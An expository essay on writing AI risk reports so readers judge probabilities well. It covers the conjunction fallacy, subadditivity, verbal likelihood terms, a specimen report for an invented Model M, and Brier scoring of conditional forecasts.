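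Stating a cause makes an outcome seem more likely, especially if readers would not have thought of the cause themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked 171 students to rank the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above drug addiction. When the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did.

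The fallacy has replicated, though not with every story. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,032 people online with two character sketches. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. On average, one group estimated that 10 out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while a separate group estimated that 19 out of 100 were both bank tellers and feminists. The error disappeared with James, a college dropout from an artistic family. The average estimate was 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who were also artists. Neither sketch resembles the forecasters' task, so the study supports the Istanbul result only indirectly.

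Some researchers doubt that the conjunction fallacy is a mistake. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* objects that a classic dice version of the problem did little to make clear that the question was about objective chances. This dispute matters less to the author of a risk report, because readers may reasonably assume that an author who gives many details has good evidence for them, but they will still overestimate the probability.

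The author should therefore describe the branches at similar length and in similar detail. If the "yes" branch names the hackers, their target and the damage, and the "no" branch takes up one line, readers will probably give the "yes" too much weight. It is safer to give every branch the same entries as well, including the evidence for it, because a single plausible cause can make one branch seem more likely even when the word counts are equal. The "no" branch should then explain why the model might fall short.

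### Why layout works better than a warning

Telling readers to be careful probably won't solve the problem. The forum essay *Burdensome Details* argues that people who correct themselves when they see the two versions side by side have not fixed the problem in general. Incentives don't help much either. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined experiments with 3,276 participants and found that paying for correct answers multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.4. In one experiment in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026), adults who thought aloud made fewer of these errors when they judged people's characters, but no fewer when they judged draws of poker chips.

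Changing the question had a much larger effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. The table shows how many students gave a higher percentage for the second group than for the first.

| How the researchers put the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
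| As percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Counts don't always prevent the error. The people who judged Linda were also counting out of 100, but each of them saw only one of the two descriptions. Counts seem to help most when readers see the whole group and the smaller group within it together.

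A report can present the running example as 10,000 imaginary models like this one. About 2,000 have the dangerous capability, and 100 of those lead to serious harm within a year. Of the 8,000 without it, 8 lead to serious harm in the same period. The total of 108 matches the overall risk of 1.08%, and readers can see that the 100 harmful cases are a small part of the 2,000. Because the models are imaginary, the counts have no more evidence behind them than the percentages.

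Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios bias people towards outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. A plan for containing a dangerous model is such a chain. If it has eight steps, and each is 95% likely to work given that the earlier ones did, the whole plan has only a 66% chance of working. A report should give the total chance of failure before describing particular failures, because no single failure will look very likely.

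### Splitting an outcome into parts raises its total

An author who describes a branch in detail often lists several ways it could come about. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) shows that people judge an outcome more likely when someone spells out its parts, and less likely when someone spells out the alternatives. In one of their experiments, participants put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%, but separate estimates for cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes added up to 73%. These figures come from MindGlitch's *Subadditivity Effect*, an unsigned explainer. Physicians at Stanford University made the same kind of error about a hypothetical emergency patient.

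Later experiments have mostly found the same effect. In one, 32 men with experience of planning searches for missing people estimated the chance that someone was outside a search area. Those who had first considered five ways the person could have left it gave a higher estimate. But when researchers split off only unlikely causes of death, students gave the total a lower probability than before. So an author who illustrates a branch with far-fetched examples may make it seem less likely.

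The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar effect among political experts, according to Econlib's (2006) summary of his book. The experts imagined different ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The exercise also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts who specialized in the subject, because those attached to one theory tended to dismiss the strange possibilities.

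These exercises come from one researcher and need repeating. The excess total is believable because it fits Tversky and Koehler's findings. The loss of accuracy is less certain, since the fact that Canada stayed together doesn't prove that a higher estimate of a break-up was unreasonable.

The simplest check is to add up the probabilities. If the total isn't 100%, scaling every figure down in proportion keeps the distortion. Suppose the evaluator in the running example starts with 20% for "yes" and 80% for "no", then considers three separate routes to a "yes" and gives them 12%, 10% and 9%. Those add up to 31% for "yes", which makes the total 111%. Scaling down gives 28% for "yes" and 72% for "no", which raises the overall risk from 1.08% to about 1.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

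It is better for the evaluator to check which figure was wrong. If listing the routes brought to mind a real one that the 20% had left out, the total of 31% could be the better estimate, and the "no" should fall to 69%. If not, the evaluator should keep the 20% and divide it among the routes.

Forecasters who give consistent answers also seem to have better judgement. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites studies that gave more weight to forecasters whose answers obeyed the rules of probability. This could make a group's forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average. A developer that surveys its staff about a dangerous capability could include a few questions that test for consistency.

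### "Low" means different things to different readers

A report whose probabilities add up can still mislead if it expresses them only in words. When experimenters asked people to put numbers on such words, people gave widely different numbers to the same word. Mellers and colleagues adapted this task for forecasters and students, using "almost impossible", "doubtful", "possible", "likely" and "almost certain" in statements about current events, such as a North Korean missile launch. The meaning of a phrase also depends on the event. People take a "good chance" of cancer to be a higher probability than a "good chance" of rain.

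If a report calls both the risk of a catastrophe and the risk of a late product "low", readers may take the word to mean two different probabilities.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Readers tended to take the panel's likelihood terms as closer to even odds than the panel defines them, even with the definitions in front of them. Their answers came closer to the official meaning when the numbers were printed next to the words. Budescu's team later found much the same in many countries, so the case for printing numbers beside words is strong. A glossary at the back of a report helps less, because readers have to remember to use it.

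A developer could avoid the confusion over Anthropic's "very low" and "low" ratings by defining its terms like this (the limits are invented):

| Word | Chance of the defined harm within a year |
|---|---|
| Very low | Below 0.1% |
| Low | 0.1% to 1% |
| Moderate | 1% to 10% |
| High | Above 10% |

On this scale, the overall risk in the running example is "low to moderate" under present safeguards (0.59% to 2.06%) and "low" with the extra safeguards (0.19% to 0.46%). The scale should apply to one defined harm, because a 1% chance of a billion dollars' damage and a 1% chance of a million deaths warrant different responses.

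The developer can base the minimum probability for "cannot rule out" on the release decision. It could use the phrase whenever the evaluator's range extends above 12.5%, the break-even point between free and restricted release. That point would be lower for a more harmful capability, so the report has to give the number each time the phrase appears.

### A specimen report

The sample below applies these remedies to the running example. It assumes the restrictions are the extra safeguards that cut the risk in the "yes" branch from 5% to 1%. The name, dates, evidence and trials are also invented. "Serious harm" means a model-assisted attack that causes at least $1 billion in damage.

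| Entry | Model M: risk report of 11 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Can Model M break into well-defended software without human help? The evaluators cannot rule it out (their range, 10% to 40%, reaches above 12.5%). They have not finished the trials. |
| Branches | Yes: 20%. No: 80%. Total: 100%. Overall risk of serious harm by 11 January 2028: low with restrictions (0.19% to 0.46%), low to moderate without them (0.59% to 2.06%). |
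| If yes | Serious harm: 1% with restrictions, 5% without. Another developer reports the same capability by 30 September 2027: 70%. Evidence for a yes: Model M broke into older versions of both trial targets. |
| If no | Serious harm: 0.1% with or without restrictions. Another developer reports the capability by 30 September 2027: 25%. Evidence for a no: Model M has so far failed against the current versions of both targets. |
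| Actions in both branches | From today, sell access only to customers whose identity the developer has checked. Keep the weights private so that the developer can withdraw the model. Pay outsiders to try to get round the restrictions. |
| Actions in one branch only | Yes: withdraw Model M within 24 hours and tell the software makers about the flaws it found. No: lift the identity checks by 19 March. |
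| Triggers | Any day until 12 March: if Model M breaks into either target, follow "yes". 12 March: if it has failed against both, follow "no". If the trials are unfinished, keep the restrictions, and the board reviews them by 26 March. Any day: if an outsider gets round the restrictions, suspend access until the developer has repaired them. |
| What would settle the question | Trials on the current versions of both targets, in which specialists supervise but offer no ideas. A success would raise the chance of a yes to between 67% and 92%. Two failures would lower it to between 1% and 7%. |
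| Who decides | The board decides whether to release, restrict or withdraw Model M. An outside evaluator with access to all the results decides whether a trigger has fired. |

The indicator entry gives the reason for the uncertainty, because more testing would not help if the dispute were about what "well-defended" means.

In the entry on branches, the printed total shows that no answer is missing. The overall risk saves readers from weighting the branches themselves.

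The two conditional entries have the same parts in the same order so that neither is more vivid than the other. Each includes a forecast about other developers because anyone can check that forecast within months, whatever happens to Model M.

The report should first list the actions that make sense in both branches, since the board can approve them today without agreeing on the odds. The actions specific to one branch show why the trials matter, because the developer would withdraw the model after a "yes" and sell it freely after a "no".

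Each trigger has a date or a period, and one applies if the trials overrun. Without that trigger, the restrictions might lapse or continue just because nobody had arranged to discuss them.

The entry on settling the question assumes that the trials would catch 90% of models that have the capability and wrongly flag 5% of those that don't. Any success would then raise the chance that the model has the capability above 50%, where withdrawing it is best, and two failures would lower the chance below 12.5%, where full release is best. Board members who started at 10% and at 40% would therefore agree on what to do. The "good" test from the earlier example, which caught 80% and wrongly flagged 10%, would not have been accurate enough, because someone who started at 40% would still be at 12.9% after a negative result, above the 12.5% limit for full release.

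The last entry separates the decision from the finding of fact. The developer profits if the answer is "no", so somebody else should say whether the model has passed or failed.

Before publishing the page, the developer could show it to ten people who had no part in writing it. It could ask each of them how likely they think it is that Model M has the capability, and what the developer will do on 12 March if the trials are unfinished. If several answer wrongly, the developer should rewrite the page. This is a more direct check than any of the experiments because it uses the actual report.

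### Can a report with branches ever be wrong?

A report that describes both a "yes" and a "no" is compatible with any outcome if it gives no odds and no dates. OpenAI's first notice about Astra, for example, was compatible with either verdict. The specimen, however, can be wrong about the 20% chance it gives to "yes" and about its forecasts in whichever branch comes true.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* defines as the sum of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an author gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is

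(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18

The second term is for the 30% chance that the event would not happen. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. A 50% forecast always scores 0.5.

The specimen has three forecasts that people could score by October 2027: the 20% chance of a yes, and the 70% and 25% chances that another developer reports the capability. The outside evaluator will decide in March whether the answer counts as a yes, although the trials will occasionally be wrong.

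| What happens | Score for "yes: 20%" | Score for "if yes, 70%" | Score for "if no, 25%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and another developer reports it | 1.28 | 0.18 | No score |
| Yes, and nobody else reports it | 1.28 | 0.98 | No score |
| No, but another developer reports it | 0.08 | No score | 1.13 |
| No, and nobody else reports it | 0.08 | No score | 0.13 |

A conditional forecast gets no score if its condition turns out to be false, because there is no outcome to compare it with. Suppose Model M turns out not to have the capability, and another developer reports the capability in June. That report doesn't confirm the 70% forecast, which was about what would happen if Model M had the capability.

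Because of the missing scores, an author could make wild claims in a branch that probably won't come true. Scoring the author on the branch's probability as well helps prevent this, since dismissing a branch that then happens worsens their score. Readers can also check whether the figures agree with each other. In the specimen, the overall chance that another developer reports the capability has to be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 25%, or 34%. If the same authors put it at 15% elsewhere, at least one of their figures is wrong, and readers can see that before any outcome is known.

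The developer's actions can also make a forecast impossible to score. The 5% chance of serious harm assumes that Model M has the capability and stays on sale without restrictions. But the developer restricts the model from the first day and withdraws it after a "yes", so the condition never holds. If no harm follows, that isn't evidence that 5% was too high. Even if the developer had sold the model freely, a year without serious harm would have been 95% likely under that forecast. Because the most important number in the report is also the hardest to check, the specimen pairs it with a forecast about other developers.

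Forecasts that depend on a decision can mislead even when people can score them. Developers are more likely to withdraw the models that worry them most. Serious incidents could therefore be as common after withdrawals as after ordinary releases even if withdrawal prevents some of them, because the withdrawn models may have been more dangerous to begin with.

A single result proves little, because an author who says 20% should see a "yes" one time in five. A score of 1.28 may therefore be bad luck. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* comes from the Good Judgment Project, which had more than a million forecasts about over 500 events to study. A developer that published three reports a year, each with five dated forecasts in each of two branches, would collect only about 15 scores a year from its conditional forecasts. Regulators could build a useful record sooner by asking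 all developers to use the same format and pooling the results.

Long-range forecasts can also be scored if they have dates. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers also considered how the results would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had obtained a nuclear bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war before then would have eliminated it.
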